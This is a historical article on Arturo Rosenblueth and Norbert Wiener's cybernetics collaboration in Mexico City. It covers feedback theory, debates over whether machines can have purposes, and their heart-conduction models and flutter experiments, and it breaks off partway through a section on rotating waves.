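# Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics collaboration in Mexico City

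## How the collaboration began, ran and ended

Between 1945 and about 1952, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener repeatedly visited Mexico City to work with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth at the Instituto Nacional de Cardiología (the Instituto). They combined animal experiments with mathematics to study heart muscle, reflexes and nerve, looking for principles of control that would apply to both living tissue and machines. In 1947 Wiener named this field cybernetics, meaning the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His 1948 book, which he dedicated to Rosenblueth, made the name famous. Their programme began with a 1943 article, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which they wrote with the engineer Julian Bigelow in Boston before the Instituto opened.

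### The Harvard dinners

Rosenblueth (1900–1970) came from Chihuahua in northern Mexico, the son of a Hungarian Jewish clothes merchant. He started medical school in Mexico City, ran out of money, and played the piano in restaurants and silent-film cinemas before finishing his training in Paris in 1927, as Guzik Glantz recounts in *Entre la experimentación y los modelos abstractos*. In 1930 he went to Harvard Medical School on a Guggenheim fellowship and joined the laboratory of Walter B. Cannon, the leading American physiologist of the day. Cannon had developed the concept of homeostasis, the body's capacity to keep its internal conditions steady. He and Rosenblueth argued that nerves pass on their signals chemically, when many physiologists thought the process was purely electrical. When illness kept Cannon from doing his own experiments, Rosenblueth did them for him. By 1944 Rosenblueth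 had written 91 papers.

Wiener (1894–1964), a child prodigy who earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen, taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919. His father, a friend of Cannon's, had taken the young Wiener to see Cannon's laboratory. The National Academy of Sciences memoir of Wiener (2024) counts homeostasis among the foundations of his later cybernetics. Wiener met Rosenblueth through Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, a Mexican physicist at MIT who had been one of Wiener's first students there. The University of Illinois Archives date the meeting to 1933.

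Rosenblueth and Wiener met at a monthly dinner that Rosenblueth ran in Vanderbilt Hall, the medical students' dining hall. Most of the guests were young scientists from the medical school, and Vallarta brought colleagues from MIT. After the meal somebody read a paper, usually on a question of scientific method, and the others criticized it. In his 1947 introduction to *Cybernetics*, reprinted in the 1961 edition, Wiener called the criticism "good-natured but unsparing". People who could not stand it did not come back. Wiener became a regular partly because the group wanted someone who could check the mathematics. Efrén del Pozo, a Mexican physiologist who had worked with Rosenblueth at Harvard, wrote in *El fisiólogo Arturo Rosenblueth* (1971) that Wiener regarded cybernetics as a product of these seminars and of the joint work that followed.

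Wiener and Rosenblueth came to believe that the most promising areas of science were the neglected ones between established fields. A physiologist who knows no mathematics cannot state his problem in terms a mathematician can handle, nor can he use the answer of a mathematician who knows no physiology. Adding more specialists of either kind does not help. Rosenblueth insisted on teams whose members each had a speciality and sound training in their colleagues' fields. For years the two men dreamed of an institute where such people would work as equals, without a powerful executive over them. They agreed on all this before they had a subject to work on.

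### From gunnery to feedback

The subject came from wartime work on anti-aircraft fire. Aircraft now flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of an anti-aircraft shell, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and Bigelow worked on a predictor, a device to extrapolate a curved flight path from its past. A pilot under fire zigzags, but his path has statistical regularities because too sudden a turn will knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the aircraft responds to its controls with a lag, and a man under strain tends to fall back on his training. The task was to find the forecasting rule that minimized the average of [x(t + h) − x̂(t + h)]², where x(t) is the plane's position at time t and x̂(t + h) is the forecast for h seconds later, computed only from positions up to time t. Wiener and Bigelow solved this problem, but the conditions of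 anti-aircraft fire turned out not to justify building special apparatus for curved paths. The government used the mathematics for smoothing data instead.

The people in the system mattered more for the later work. One man flew the plane and, in most installations, another pointed the gun, and the designers needed a mathematical description of both. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that what control engineers call feedback is an essential factor in voluntary movement.

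In negative feedback, a system measures the gap between its present state and a target state and uses that measurement to reduce the gap. Rosenblueth's example was a person reaching for a glass of water. Through the eyes and the senses in muscles and joints, the person continually senses how far the hand still has to go and adjusts the movement accordingly. A servomechanism, such as a target-seeking torpedo, is a machine that uses negative feedback to steer itself towards a target.

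Wiener's example was the steering engine of a ship. The helmsman turns the wheel, which sets a target angle for the tiller. A linkage compares the positions of the wheel and tiller and keeps steam valves open while they differ. Steam turns the tiller, and the tiller's movement shuts the valves as it nears the target angle. If friction or a heavy sea holds the tiller back, the mismatch persists, the valves admit more steam on one side, and the turning force rises. The ship therefore responds to the wheel in much the same way whatever the load on the rudder.

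The arrangement fails when the correction is too violent or comes too late. The rudder overshoots, the engine corrects in the other direction, the rudder overshoots by more, and the mechanism goes into a growing oscillation that engineers call hunting. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a controller measures the gap e once per step and corrects by k times that amount, so that the next gap is (1 − k)e. Starting from a gap of 10:

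- With k = 0.5 the gap runs 10, 5, 2.5 and closes smoothly.
- With k = 1.5 it runs 10, −5, 2.5: the system overshoots but settles.
- With k = 2.5 it runs 10, −15, 22.5, which is hunting.

Positive feedback corresponds to a negative k, so the system widens the gap. With k = −0.5, a gap of 10 grows to 15, then 22.5, and never changes sign.

Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether patients ever show anything like hunting, and his answer led the three of them to the 1943 paper. Rosenblueth had presented its ideas the year before in New York, at a meeting on inhibition in the nervous system sponsored by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation. Cannon had been invited but could not attend, and he recommended Rosenblueth in his place, as Guzik Glantz relates in *Analogías entre hombre y máquina* (2014). The three men saw the paper as a statement of their research programme. It called for many experiments,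 and they had no laboratory of their own in which to do them.

### Rosenblueth's move to the Instituto

Cannon gave notice of his retirement in 1941, after thirty-five years as head of his department. Many colleagues believed that he wanted Rosenblueth to succeed him, but Rosenblueth was not among the candidates. Guzik Glantz, working from Cannon's correspondence, suggests several reasons: Harvard may have wanted a change from Cannon's line, Rosenblueth was Mexican and of Jewish descent at a time of strong antisemitism, and his blunt manner had made him enemies. The school then told Rosenblueth that his contract would end in 1944.

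The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch wanted Rosenblueth at the University of Illinois, for a project that had American government money and partly military aims and would have required him to give up his Mexican nationality. Rosenblueth was also offered a post in Philadelphia researching infantile paralysis. He chose the offer from the cardiologist Ignacio Chávez, who was founding the Instituto and needed a head for its laboratory of physiology and pharmacology. Before accepting, Rosenblueth asked Chávez to make it possible for Cannon and Wiener to come for research stays, and Chávez agreed. The visits were therefore planned from the start, although in Wiener's account they begin with an invitation to a mathematics meeting.

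The Instituto opened on 18 April 1944 as a heart hospital that would also do research and train specialists. Mexico had very little experimental science at the time. By Guzik Glantz's count, only two people in the country, one of them Rosenblueth, had held posts that let them do physiological research full time. *Arturo Rosenblueth y el desarrollo de la ciencia en México*, in the Revista de la Universidad de México (1971), describes Rosenblueth's return as a decisive stage in the growth of Mexican biomedicine. The architect had planned a spacious laboratory on an upper floor, but Rosenblueth got three small rooms in the basement. He and his assistant, the army doctor Juan García Ramos, fitted them out themselves with apparatus donated by Harvard and odds and ends that García Ramos brought from old warehouses by motorcycle. Chávez then raised $80,000 from a benefactor, Manuel Suárez, for a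 separate physiology building, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $18,000 to equip it.

This probably explains why sources disagree about when the department was founded. Guarner-Lans and López-Marure (2020), in *Historical review of the Department of Physiology on the 75th anniversary*, say it was founded in 1947 and housed in the Manuel Suárez pavilion. Guzik Glantz describes Rosenblueth experimenting in the basement and publishing as head of the laboratory in 1944. The later date seems to refer to the new building, in which case Wiener's first two visits took place in the improvised rooms.

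### The visits

Cannon came to Mexico City first, in 1945, but he fell ill, returned to Boston and died that October. Wiener arrived that summer and stayed about ten weeks. The Mexican Mathematical Society had invited him to its June meeting in Guadalajara, and a research commission under Vallarta, who was by then back in Mexico, seconded the invitation. The Instituto lodged him in the interns' quarters. Once he had recovered from the altitude, he and Rosenblueth began studying the conduction of impulses through heart muscle, a problem they had already discussed with Cannon. They presented some first results at Guadalajara. In their free time they played Chinese checkers, because Rosenblueth was much better at chess.

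Wiener's recollections of this first stay conflict. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) placed it in 1944 and remembered starting work at once on clonus, a rhythmic series of muscle contractions set off by a stretch or tap. In his earlier introduction to *Cybernetics*, he dated the visit to 1945 and the clonus experiments to a year later. The introduction is more reliable because he wrote it about two years after the event and because it fits with Cannon's last journey, which Guzik Glantz dates to 1945 from Cannon's papers.

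In the summer of 1946 Wiener came back with Rockefeller support, and this time the two men studied clonus in cats. They reported the results in New York that autumn but held off publishing because they felt they had worked too fast. Wiener spent the summer and autumn of 1947 in Mexico while they repeated the experiments. Rosenblueth was busy with his new building for part of that stay, and Wiener used the time to write *Cybernetics*. Wiener made more trips until 1952, and they tended to get shorter and further apart, according to Guzik Glantz.

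Later accounts simplify this history. In *Dr. Arturo Rosenblueth Stearns (1900-1970) en el Instituto Nacional de Cardiología*, Guadalajara Boo (2012) writes that Wiener spent a single sabbatical year in Mexico, which cannot be right because Wiener himself listed separate stays. The article also wrongly credits Wiener with building an early computer in 1948.

### The five-year plan and the unwritten book

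After the 1946 visit, Wiener and Rosenblueth sought a steadier arrangement from the Rockefeller Foundation, where they had friends. Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences side, had overseen the wartime predictor work, and Robert Morison, on the medical side, had been a regular at the Harvard dinners. Under a five-year agreement, Wiener was to spend six months at the Instituto every other year, and Rosenblueth six months at MIT in the years between. They planned to do experiments in Mexico and use the periods at MIT to work on theory and design a course that would train newcomers in both mathematics and biology. Wiener explained that the laboratory centre was to be in Mexico because nobody wanted to pay for two sets of equipment and the foundation was keen to build up science in Latin America.

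The exchange was designed to run in both directions, but Guzik Glantz reports that the foundation's grant paid for Wiener's travel to the Instituto and not for Rosenblueth's to MIT, because the foundation wanted Rosenblueth to stay in Mexico. The partners had used about $10,000 of the $27,000 by 1952, when they and the foundation agreed to stop.

Wiener gave a different account in the mid-1950s, writing that they had kept to the programme "with slight modifications" and that only one half-year remained, which Rosenblueth was to spend in Boston. He also mentioned research done during one of Rosenblueth's stays in Cambridge, so Rosenblueth travelled north at least once, presumably on other funds. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the plan succeeded, but they agree in one respect, because the half-year Wiener listed as outstanding was one of Rosenblueth's, and those were the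 ones without funding.

Guzik Glantz gives two further reasons for the breakdown, both taken from Wiener's autobiography. First, the partners kept different hours. Wiener rose early and had his best ideas in the morning, whereas Rosenblueth got going in the afternoon and worked hard into the night. Second, they disagreed about when they had enough data. Wiener thought they could start writing their joint book, but Rosenblueth wanted more experiments first. They had already disagreed in this way over the clonus study, which satisfied Wiener but not Rosenblueth, and the paper never appeared.

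Most of the surviving testimony about this quarrel comes from Wiener, who was a party to it. He complained that Rosenblueth became too attached to the result he expected and spent too much effort rescuing work that had failed. People who worked in the laboratory remembered almost the opposite. In a story that Guadalajara Boo repeats, a student proposed leaving out the one cat whose readings did not match the others, and Rosenblueth told him to record what he had found, because in that laboratory only the cat was right. Both descriptions could fit a man who was slow to release a paper.

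The funding terms are the only cause Wiener left out, and the only one supported by evidence other than his own account. Guzik Glantz takes the sums from the foundation's annual reports, but her evidence that the foundation wanted to keep Rosenblueth in Mexico is second-hand, from a 1987 Harvard thesis by Louisa Barclay Benton. The money probably did more to end the exchange than the clash of habits, since the two men had put up with each other's habits for years.

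The book got no further than notes. In 2005 Guzik Glantz went to the MIT archives hoping to find draft chapters. The folder held mathematical jottings on newsprint, graph paper, plain sheets and calculation pads. She could not follow the jottings and left it to mathematicians to interpret them.

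## The argument that machines can have purposes, and its critics

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to restore the respectability of teleology, or explanation by purposes, which many scientists of the time distrusted. They proposed a narrow meaning for it that an engineer could accept, within a single scheme for describing what machines and living things do. The seven-page paper contains definitions and examples but no experiments, so its argument depends on whether the definitions are consistent and capture what people mean by purpose.

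### The classification

They began by choosing the behavioristic method, in which an investigator studies an object only through its inputs and outputs. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes the object. They called the study of how an object works inside "functional." The comparison between a torpedo and a cat depends on the behavioristic method because the two have almost nothing in common inside. As Nahas (2025) points out in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote in 1945 that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input.

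Under this method, behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings. That covers nearly everything, so the three men in effect used four questions to divide it up.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
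| Do signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback-controlled, or teleological: a target-seeking torpedo | Without feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. For example, a torpedo's goal is to reach its target ship.

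A machine can have a use without being purposeful in this sense. A clock has a use, but its hands do not move towards any particular final condition. A gun also has a use, but someone can fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how it works. Designers deliberately make roulette wheels purposeless. A target-seeking torpedo does the seeking itself, so the three men called its purpose intrinsic.

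Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A snake's strike falls outside this definition because it is so fast that nerve impulses would probably not have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before it was over.

The three men ranked predictions by order. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction because the cat must foresee only one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must foresee the paths of both target and stone, which is second-order prediction. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires a still higher order. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, since scent carries information about position but not about time. They guessed that the nervous systems of rats and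 dogs rule out third- or fourth-order predictions, while people may be capable of much higher ones. They had no data on this, but an experimenter might use the scheme to grade tests of animal behaviour.

Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper erased the difference between machines, animals and humans, but it did so only for behaviour. The three men found deep differences when they compared machines and organisms functionally. Organisms consist largely of big protein molecules and machines of metal. A television receiver builds its picture by scanning one point after another, some 20 million times a second, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working simultaneously. No machine could yet write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary. On method, they claimed only that nobody had so far found a difference in kind that would require scientists to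 study machines and organisms in different ways.

### Purpose tremor and the cerebellum

The paper's one medical claim came from the question about hunting that Wiener and Bigelow had asked Rosenblueth. In Wiener's recollection, which Nahas quotes, Rosenblueth immediately answered that there was a well-known condition of this kind, called purpose tremor, often associated with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

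A patient with purpose tremor shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings from side to side, and the swings grow as the glass gets nearer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with a machine whose feedback has too little damping and therefore turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies. A delay in the correction can cause this reversal. If the error is e(t) = A sin(ωt) and the correction arrives after a delay τ, the correction is −k·e(t − τ). When ωτ = π, the delay lasts half a cycle and the correction becomes −kA sin(ωt − π) = +kA sin(ωt), which adds to the error. With a delay of a tenth of a second, this happens at five cycles a second.

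The three men suggested from this resemblance that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Poorly damped feedback produces growing swings, and so do these patients' cerebellar injuries, so the cerebellum presumably does the damping. This conclusion could be wrong even if the evidence is sound, because a longer delay or an excessive correction would look much the same from outside, and an injury can upset a function that the injured part does not itself perform. But an experiment could refute this claim, unlike the definitions, and the clonus work in Mexico was an attempt to test the feedback account in this way.

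### Causes that lie in the future

The three men thought teleology had lost its standing because people took it to require a cause that comes later than its effect. If the hit on the ship explains why the torpedo turned, then a later event has produced an earlier one, and a torpedo that sinks on the way turned for no reason. Feedback removes this difficulty because the torpedo responds at each moment to the present difference between its heading and the direction of the ship. The hit, if there is one, is an effect of those turns. A teleological system can therefore be fully deterministic.

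Later writers have put the point more clearly. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes feedback as present causes acting in a circle, as when the valve of a toilet cistern lets in the water that will shut it. The essay *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* separates two ideas conflated in the phrase "final cause" and connects the scientifically acceptable one with negative feedback. People looking for mislaid car keys have a clear goal, but they are guided by past experience, not by the future event of finding the keys.

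In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposefulness, as they defined it, was "quite independent of causality, initial or final". This is odd, because a feedback loop is plainly a causal arrangement. Nahas considers whether they meant to contrast circular with one-way causation, or to offer purpose as a mere description, and concludes that they most likely assigned causes to the study of inner workings and purposes to the study of behaviour. That reading fits the paper's last sentences best, but if purpose belongs only to outward description, then the torpedo's mechanism, not its purpose, explains why it turned.

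Even so, the case against backward causes holds. Wimsatt observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* (1970) that the critics mainly attacked the black-box method and the choice of the word "teleological" instead. Both sides took the concept of feedback more or less for granted.

### Two weak points in the definitions

The three men defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which leaves open who does the interpreting. They admitted that this was vague but kept the concept because of voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses a purpose, not a series of muscle contractions, and the movements follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain sets off movements without a purpose, and they thought this was why physiologists had made so little progress in explaining voluntary movement. They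 concluded that purpose was a physiological fact. But this defence relies on what people know about themselves from inside and on how the brain works, and the behavioristic method leaves both out. It also gives no reason to think that machines such as torpedoes have purposes.

A better defence would give up the vague class and rely on feedback, which an observer can test for by moving the target while the behaviour is under way. If the object changes course to follow the target, and keeps doing so however the target moves, then signals from the target are controlling it. A striking snake fails this test, because if the frog moves after the strike has begun, the snake hits the place where the frog was. The three men did not spell out such a test, but it suits their method, since the observer doesn't need to look inside the object.

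The other weak point is a contradiction, or a near-contradiction. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but in the same paragraph they introduced purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses. In their example of a snake striking at a frog, the snake needs a signal from the frog to start its strike, but no signal corrects the strike afterwards. This accounts for the snake but not for their other example, a machine that someone sets to run into a luminous object although it cannot detect light. That machine receives no signal from its goal. Only the person who aimed it was seeking the goal, and they had denied that a gun has a purpose for the same reason, so the simplest repair is to say that the machine has no purpose either.

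### The exchange with Richard Taylor

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, responded to the paper after Wiener's *Cybernetics* had made it look important. The journal *Philosophy of Science* published his criticism in 1950, followed immediately by a reply and a rejoinder.

Some of the objections are minor. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that a perfectly still object "behaves", by the 1943 definition, if things around it are moving. This is true but does not weaken the argument, since Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had said that "behavior" alone was too broad a term to be useful. Taylor also complained that they never defined "correlation", but conceded that a more exact meaning would not alter their argument.

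Taylor's counterexamples are more damaging. A roulette wheel with a weight in it keeps coming to rest in the same position, and a clock might happen to break down at midnight on 1 January. Both reach a final condition in a definite correlation with something else, so by the definition both have acquired a purpose. Taylor thought that nobody could identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in the purposes of people.

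Rosenblueth, by then settled in Mexico City, wrote the reply with Wiener but without Bigelow. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) remarked that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper. They conceded the point about the roulette wheel by broadening their classification. In 1943 only active objects could be purposeful. Nahas reports that they now also allowed passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of the weighted wheel and the compass needle, and reserved "teleological" for certain active objects. They still insisted that an observer must be able to recognize purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about the nature of the thing that acts. *The Engineering of Purpose* reproduces their best example, a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis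 of the car's behaviour if it were driven by mechanical sense organs and controls rather than a human being.

The clock is fairly easy to deal with. If someone held its pendulum still for an hour the day before it was due to break down, it would presumably break down an hour late, because nothing in it makes up for the delay. The clock reaches that state without being directed to it. The weighted wheel is harder, and accepting it as purposeful means accepting that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has a purpose too.

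The compass needle even passes the test of recovering from a disturbance. If someone pushes it aside by a small angle θ, the earth's magnetism turns it back with a force proportional to −θ, and a simple servomechanism corrects itself by the same rule. An observer who plotted only the two movements could not tell them apart. But magnetism supplies all the energy for the needle's return, whereas in a ship's steering engine the mismatch between wheel and rudder only opens a valve, and steam does the work. The 1943 paper's scheme needs the division between active and passive behaviour to distinguish a torpedo from a compass, though the paper seems to treat that division as a preliminary.

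In his rejoinder Taylor praised the reply for its clarity, accepted a rebuke for not having offered his own account of purpose, and gave one. Behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires some outcome and acts in a way it believes will help bring that outcome about. The belief need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about it. On this account the human driver has a purpose but the self-steering car does not. Taylor added that the thesis that machines can have purposes was hardly new, because the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical one in 1917, including the examples of thermostats and steam-engine governors. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had tied purpose to the agent's expectation, which is closer to Taylor's view than to Wiener's.

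Taylor's account fits ordinary speech better, but he seems to have agreed that people must judge purposes from behaviour, except in their own case. The two sides therefore had the same evidence. They disagreed about whether purpose was a pattern in the behaviour, as Rosenblueth and Wiener held, or something behind it that the pattern indicated, as Taylor held. Nahas relates a similar dispute among psychologists. In the 1920s Edward Tolman tried to locate purpose in behaviour itself, but his student Zing-Yang Kuo objected that he was really inferring it, and Tolman soon conceded. Taylor also weakens his position by allowing for unconscious beliefs, because he then needs some further reason to deny that a car has beliefs when it steers round obstacles to pursue its victim.

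### Failed goals and missing goals

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1953 that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) confuses serving a purpose with having one, because it treats a torpedo that misses a ship like a patient with purpose tremor who spills his water. In Jonas's view, the torpedo wanted nothing, and only the people who launched it have failed to get what they wanted, whereas the patient has failed at something he was trying to do himself.

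A defender can answer that a servomechanism has a built-in standard, the state in which its error is zero. A torpedo that a current sweeps off course falls short of that state. But if a mechanic crosses two wires and the torpedo steers away from ships, it succeeds every time when judged by what its mechanism now does, and anyone who calls it faulty must appeal to what its makers intended. The defence therefore gives only a limited sense in which a machine can fail, and Jonas was asking for more.

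He also objected to the phrase "final condition". Every organism's final condition is death, so the phrase, read literally, would make death the goal of life. This objection can be answered. When a healthy animal is chilled, its body works to warm itself again, as Cannon's research on homeostasis would lead one to expect. No comparable process pushes a recovering animal back toward death, which comes when the correction fails. The objection does show that "final" was a poor choice of word. A body that holds its temperature steady never arrives at a last state, so "target state" would have been better.

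In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised the problem of goals that do not exist. The 1943 definition makes a goal a correlation with another object or event, and it requires signals from the goal. Yet a person can hunt for a pin in a room that contains no pin, an example that Perry had used in 1918 and that Nahas links with Scheffler's argument. The hunt is still purposeful, although there is no pin to send signals or enter into a correlation.

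Engineers can reply that a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a house with a broken boiler still has a target, because the target is a setting in the device, and the error is the gap between that setting and the thermometer reading. If the searcher carries the goal in a similar way, the search still has a goal even though the pin is missing. But this answer requires looking inside the object, which the behavioristic method does not permit. One could try to rely on behaviour alone by saying that the search would stop if a pin turned up. But it would also stop if the searcher got tired, and a record of behaviour may not show which ending was the goal. Scheffler's problem therefore defeats the 1943 definition as it stands, but not a theory of feedback that can refer to inner settings.

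### Whether a goal needs an owner

Nahas turns Jonas's complaint into the general principle that a goal must belong to an agent. A machine gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, so explaining the purposes of organisms by comparing them with machines assumes what needs to be explained. Jonas and the French philosophers Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon distinguished organisms from machines by how living things maintain their own existence. An organism must keep taking in matter and energy to survive, whereas a torpedo in storage remains a torpedo without doing anything. An organism can also set itself new goals when conditions change.

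Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that where a goal comes from and how a system pursues it are separate questions. A soldier may get his goal from a commander and still pursue it intelligently. Jonas had considered people acting under orders, and he objected that this leaves the commander's purpose unexplained, since borrowed purposes must eventually come from someone with purposes of their own. That seems right, but the 1943 paper was not meant to explain where purposes first come from.

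They could also ask for a test. Nahas argues that agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life, but concedes that the theory behind this account may not specify well enough when it applies. An experimenter can at least test whether a movement is under feedback control. Nahas has a stronger point about the word "intrinsic". As used in 1943, it meant that the steering happens inside the machine. In the older philosophical sense, a purpose is intrinsic to a thing when it is the thing's own. The torpedo's purpose is intrinsic only in the 1943 sense, and some of the disagreement comes from using one word for both.

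Conceptual argument can expose confusions like that one and test definitions with counterexamples, but it cannot show whether a cat's leg or a patient's hand is under the kind of control that the three men described. William T. Powers, who built a theory of behaviour on feedback, wrote in 1978 that all the arguments about inner purposes, including his own and the 1943 paper's, had been qualitative and that none had yet settled the issue. Measurement could show whether the leg or the hand is controlled in that way, but it would not by itself satisfy Jonas or Nahas, who could accept every laboratory measurement and still ask whose purpose the movement served.

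## The mathematics and experiments on heart, muscle and nerve

The first research in Mexico City was about the heart, although the 1943 paper had been about purposeful movement. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener traced the choice to an analogy that he and Rosenblueth had discussed with Cannon. Muscles in an epileptic fit may contract steadily or in rhythmic jerks, and the heart can similarly go into a steady spasm, beat or fibrillate. Heart muscle also carries impulses as nerve does, but its branching and crossing fibres form a simpler network than nerve cells, which connect through junctions called synapses that have their own rules. The Instituto was a heart hospital, and although it never confined Rosenblueth to the heart, the two men were glad to contribute to its main purpose.

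### A wave that circles an obstacle

*The mathematical formulation of the problem of conduction of impulses* (Wiener and Rosenblueth, 1946) deals with two disorders of heart rhythm: flutter, a fast, regular beat, and fibrillation, which is irregular and uncoordinated. The paper fills 61 pages of the July 1946 issue of the Instituto's journal, although *Cybernetics* dates it to 1948.

In their model, every point of the tissue is resting, excited or refractory. A resting point becomes excited when a wave of excitation reaches it. It then becomes refractory, which means that nothing can excite it again for a short time, and afterwards returns to rest. The wave travels at one constant speed in every direction as long as there is resting tissue ahead. The model leaves out voltages, ions and the force of contraction.

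Two waves that meet head-on die out, because each runs into tissue that the other has just left refractory. Stimulating one point on a ring of muscle sends waves in both directions, and they die out when they meet on the far side. But if the muscle on one side of that point is still refractory from an earlier beat, only one wave starts. It can travel all the way round, and if the starting point has recovered by then, it goes round again.

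A wave travelling at speed u around a ring of circumference L completes each circuit in time L/u, and it keeps circulating if this time is greater than the refractory period R. Wiener and Rosenblueth's analysis was the first theoretical analysis of an excitation circulating on a ring, according to Glass in *Dynamics of Cardiac Arrhythmias* (1996).

For example, if the wave moves at 0.5 metres a second and the refractory period is 0.2 seconds, the wave travels 10 centimetres before the tissue behind it recovers, so it needs a path longer than that.

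- On a 12-centimetre path, a circuit takes 0.24 seconds, which gives 250 beats a minute.
- On a 14-centimetre path, the wave also survives, but the rate drops to about 214 a minute.
- On a 9-centimetre path, the wave gets back after 0.18 seconds, finds refractory muscle and dies.

A drug that lengthened the refractory period to 0.25 seconds, without changing the speed, would stop the wave on the 12-centimetre path.

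The wall of a heart chamber is closer to a sheet than a ring, but a ring of muscle surrounds an obstacle such as the opening of a large vein. Excitation reaches each point of the sheet by the quickest route, which follows the edge of the obstacle and then leaves it in a straight line. The wave front therefore has the curve that the end of a taut string traces as it unwinds from the obstacle. Each circuit sends one wave across the rest of the chamber, so the beat is fast but regular.

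To model fibrillation, Wiener and Rosenblueth replaced the uniform sheet with a random network of fibres and studied its conduction statistically. A wave front can break up in such a network because impulses reach a junction by routes of different lengths, and some stop at refractory fibres while others travel on. Wiener said only that this gave "a certain possible understanding" of fibrillation, and in 1947 he wrote that both parts of the paper needed considerable revision. Oliver Selfridge, a young mathematician at MIT, took on the theory of flutter and published notes on it in the Instituto's journal in 1948. Walter Pitts, a logician who had joined Wiener at MIT, extended the statistics of random networks to nerve cells.

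The account of fibrillation has held up less well than that of flutter. In *Electrical Instability in Cardiac Muscle*, Winfree (1989) wrote that nobody yet understood fibrillation in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and that its early stages are strikingly rhythmic. A random network might describe the later stages, when the activity has broken up, but it does not explain the rhythmic early ones.

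### Flutter in dogs

Physiologists already knew that waves could circulate in living tissue. In 1913 George Mines cut a ring of muscle from a dog's heart and rapidly stimulated one point on it, which set a pulse travelling around the ring. When he cut through the ring, the pulse stopped. Thomas Lewis later reported circular movement in the atria, the upper chambers, of dogs' hearts. The 1946 model added the quantitative prediction that flutter should be slower when the wave has to go around a longer obstacle.

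Rosenblueth and Juan García Ramos tested this in 1947. As Guadalajara Boo describes, they crushed an area of a dog's atrium near the lower of the two great veins that enter it, then applied trains of electrical stimuli. Crushed muscle does not conduct, so it acts as a hole in the sheet. The stimuli started a self-sustaining circulating wave. When they lengthened the obstacle, the flutter cycle lengthened too. This is good evidence for a circulating wave, since a single spot of muscle firing on its own would have no obvious reason to slow down when they crushed more tissue elsewhere.

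It was less clear whether flutter in patients worked the same way. At the Instituto, Enrique Cabrera and Demetrio Sodi recorded the changing direction of the heart's electrical activity in 16 patients and found a pattern consistent with a circuit in the atrium. Myron Prinzmetal disagreed. He placed a crystal of aconitine, a plant poison, on the right atrium and produced a fast, regular rhythm that looked like flutter but came from one spot. He accepted that crushing the atrium could produce a circulating wave, but called the method artificial, and his high-speed films showed no such wave. Rosenblueth replied that his experiments left no doubt about the mechanism in people. He had reason to be sure about his dogs, but the crush experiments could not establish what happened in an uncrushed human heart. The journal *Circulation* brought the rivals together in a symposium in 1953, where two other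 participants, Alfred Pick and Louis Katz, concluded that the question was still open.

In 1965 Rafael Méndez produced both rhythms in the same dog. He isolated a small part of the right atrium and put aconitine there, while a wave circulated in the rest. Potassium stopped the aconitine rhythm but not the circulating wave, and quinidine stopped both. The experiment proves that two different mechanisms can produce similar electrocardiograms, but it doesn't show which one occurs in patients. Guadalajara Boo nevertheless regards this as incontrovertible proof that Rosenblueth was right about flutter.

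In 1978 Gustavo Pastelín and Méndez reported producing flutter in dogs without crushing the atrium, which answered the complaint about artificial obstacles. Cardiologists have since mapped the circuits in patients' atria in three dimensions, and now treat flutter by destroying tissue at one point on the circuit. This works for the same reason that cutting Mines's ring did. Guadalajara Boo credits modern diagnosis and treatment of flutter to Rosenblueth's experiments, which is too generous given what Mines and Lewis had already done.

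### Rotating waves without an obstacle

Wiener and Rosenblueth also argued, in what they called a theorem, that flutter cannot start in a uniform sheet without holes if every point is at first either resting or excited. Under their rules, each excited patch sends out a complete ring-shaped wave. Rings from different patches merge and cancel where they meet, leaving no front with a loose end that could curl round.

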